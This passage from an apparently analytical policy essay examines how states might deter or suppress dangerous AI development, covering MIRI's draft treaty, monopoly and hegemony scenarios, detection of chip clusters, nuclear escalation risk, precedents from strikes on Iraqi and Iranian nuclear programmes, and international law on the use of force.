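Under MAIM, the United States and China would threaten each other, whereas the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have them agree to stop trying to build superintelligence and jointly threaten anyone who continued. The treaty allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group that is trying to build it, whether or not it has signed. Except in emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage AI development with cyber operations, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force.

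The draft treaty requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate, and bars members from using them to take territory or change a government. As soon as security allows, the attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. A state that leaves the treaty must first give up its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target if it resumes dangerous work.

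Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think vague threats deter less. But any member could act alone on "credible evidence", and the treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine the council condemning either.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) draws a comparison with alliances between enemies who faced a worse threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union. Such coalitions exist to defeat a threat rather than deter it, and MIRI thinks the same may be necessary with AI, because some governments or companies could want superintelligence so much that no threat would deter them. MIRI also argues that states will accept enormous costs when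 they believe their survival is at stake, citing the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States over 40 percent of its annual output.

Most of these coalitions faced an enemy whose armies were already fighting. MIRI accepts that critics could say the danger from AI is not clear, not external and perhaps not something a coalition can defeat. The objection that the danger is not external is especially awkward, because the United States and China are the leading developers and the coalition would first have to stop its own members' work.

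MIRI's proposed coalition would stop building AGI itself, which gives it some standing to demand the same of others. An AGI club that kept building AGI while bombing outsiders for doing so would have a much weaker case, and outsiders would have good reason to suspect it wanted a monopoly.

### Monopoly and hegemony

A monopoly need not be sinister. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider it one of four arrangements that could plausibly govern states' military AI:

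- A few major powers keep advanced AI to themselves, agree on rules for its use and share some of its benefits. This resembles the nuclear treaty, so they call it NPT+.
- All states accept limits on development, with inspections to enforce them.
- One international body controls the most advanced AI.
- One actor becomes dominant, perhaps because its lead keeps growing or because it uses a temporary advantage to make itself permanently stronger. They call this de facto hegemony.

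They find NPT+ the most feasible, because it has the best precedent and leaves the major powers' position intact. But it does little about competition among those powers, so it is enough only if those powers stop gaining from taking risks as AI improves. Limits on everyone would cover more of the danger. They found no clear case, however, of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers did agree to ban biological weapons, but they already had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

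Limits that apply to every state also depend on being able to suppress a violator's programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states must be able to discover a violation early and be confident that they could disrupt it in time, by conventional military means if necessary. Many agreements deter violations through the threat of later punishment, but a single breach involving advanced AI might make the violator too strong to punish.

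An international monopoly might need less force. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, prepared for the American government, proposed putting the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, including uranium mines, under an international authority, but the plan failed. A similar body for AI would control essential inputs such as advanced chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the body's lead might grow so large that nobody else would try to catch up.

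That would discourage an outsider that wants to win, but it might not discourage a careless or malicious one. The same paper notes that if even modest AI allowed people to make powerful biological weapons, staying ahead would not be enough, and some form of global inspection would still be necessary.

States would also worry that a rival might capture the monopoly. One simple safeguard is to put the monopoly's data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them in an emergency. Members would then accept the threat of suppression themselves, which might make it easier to ask outsiders to do the same. Poorer countries could not carry out such a strike and would have to trust those that could.

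A state can establish hegemony without the consent of others. The United States briefly had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and did not use it to stop every other state from getting them. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever first builds transformative AI. In the earlier example with three outsiders, a hegemon that shut down their programmes would cut the total risk of catastrophe from 15.1 percent to its own 1 percent. But if it neglected safety so much on the way to hegemony that its own risk rose above 15.1 percent, the world would have been safer with all four developers. The calculation leaves out what the hegemon might do with its power.

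### Finding the computers

Members have to find a programme before they can attack it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, but are unsure whether they could locate those with 1,000. They calculate that 16 such chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, their treaty's limit for a training run. The times below assume that larger clusters work just as efficiently.

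| H100 chips at the site | How hard it is to find | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps quite hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

If a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train, an outsider needs a site that members can probably find. But if better algorithms keep cutting that amount by two-thirds each year, three years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do in six weeks the training that would take them more than three years today. An outsider might also split its training among several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI progress will eventually no longer require large data centres, so threats against them would stop working.

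Members may also attack the wrong place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there. In the running example, an attack at a 10 percent risk averts 10 units of harm if the intelligence is right and none if it is wrong, but causes 7 units of harm either way. Members should therefore be at least 70 percent sure of their target.

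Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are now too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that protecting AI projects against sabotage would take much time and effort and make a developer less competitive. Suppression may therefore be easier now than later, which gives a worried state another reason to strike early.

### Nuclear-armed outsiders

China, which has nuclear weapons, would be the most capable country outside an American-led club. If nuclear retaliation would cost members 200, as much as an AI catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, an attack averts an expected loss of 10 and costs 1. The net benefit of 9 justifies the attack only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 4.5 percent, and nobody could be confident that it was that low after bombing a Chinese data centre.

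Delaney considers the opposite case, in which China attacks American projects. Its options range from cyberattacks and cutting cables to assassinating researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. Cyberattacks are already routine, but nuclear-armed rivals have avoided major direct wars with each other. This suggests club members might get away with covertly sabotaging a nuclear power's AI, but perhaps not with missile strikes.

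The more likely a government thinks an AI catastrophe is, the more danger it will accept to prevent one. If club members put the risk from an outsider's programme at 50 percent, they would attack it even with a 24 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. This helps explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A government that puts the risk at 1 percent would consider such a strike reckless.

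### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the raid's effects using Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that it had forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but had also prompted it to begin a secret weapons programme. A decade later, despite a lot of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

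Iran's nuclear programme has survived several kinds of pressure. After the Stuxnet cyberattack and years of sanctions, Iran accepted limits in a 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years.

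Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency soon after the strikes. In the following months, inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is fairly close to weapons grade. The strikes damaged Iran's facilities but left other governments knowing less about its most dangerous material.

A short delay is worth much less than was assumed in the running example. If the outsider's 10 percent risk builds up evenly over ten years, a two-year delay removes a fifth of it. The attack then averts a loss of 4 units but causes a loss of 7. Members could attack again every two years, but five attacks would cause a loss of 35 and avert only 20. They would do better using the first delay to reach an agreement or learn how to make advanced AI safe.

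Attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes are weak evidence about how an attack on China would go, because neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An outsider could also copy its models to another country before an attack, which it could not do with a reactor. But it would struggle to replace thousands of advanced chips if the club controlled the supply.

### The law on the use of force

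The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The main exceptions are self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51, and action the Security Council has authorised. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept it bombing a project that might cause an accident years later.

Scher and colleagues base their protective actions on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that the speed and scale of the danger could make pre-emptive action necessary. This is a very broad reading of the article, because a government that trains an unsafe model endangers others without attacking them. Israel also claimed self-defence after the Osirak raid, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

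Members of a treaty could agree not to treat protective actions against one another as aggression. They could not waive a non-member's rights, and the UN Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it. The clearest legal route would be a Security Council resolution. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold two of the five vetoes, but Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution, including one aimed at itself.

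Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They regard an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence as something close to an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Under current law, Rehman and colleagues have the stronger argument when the threat is to bomb. The law on cyber sabotage is less clear, because lawyers disagree about whether spoiling a training run counts as force.

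*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI firms and scientists become lawful targets in wartime if armies use their systems. Civilians normally keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and it is unclear when writing training code would count as doing so. A data centre may also serve hospitals and banks as well as the army, so destroying it could harm many people with no part in AI development.

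### Deterrence or secrecy

The threat of suppression could persuade an outsider to stop its programme or to continue it in secret. Suppose a programme with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe will be either abandoned or hidden if threatened, and that hiding it doubles the risk because its researchers can no longer get outside advice or admit to mistakes. The threat then reduces the risk only if the outsider is more likely to stop than to hide.

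Iraq hid its nuclear work after it was attacked in 1981, and Iran shut out inspectors after it was attacked in 2025. Both cases suggest that a state whose programme has been attacked has a strong reason to hide the next one. They do not show what happens when a threat alone is enough, and such cases are hard to find because a state that quietly drops its plans attracts little attention.

Members could reduce that temptation by promising not to attack a site that stays open to inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and argues that early agreements against secrecy may be essential if states are to rely on threats of sabotage. Delaney adds that those who favour deterrence should want data centres built far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely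 to start a war.

These measures require an outsider to leave its most valuable machines exposed to states it doesn't trust. The outsider is more likely to agree if the club's own data centres are equally exposed, and if it can expect more than survival in return for staying visible.
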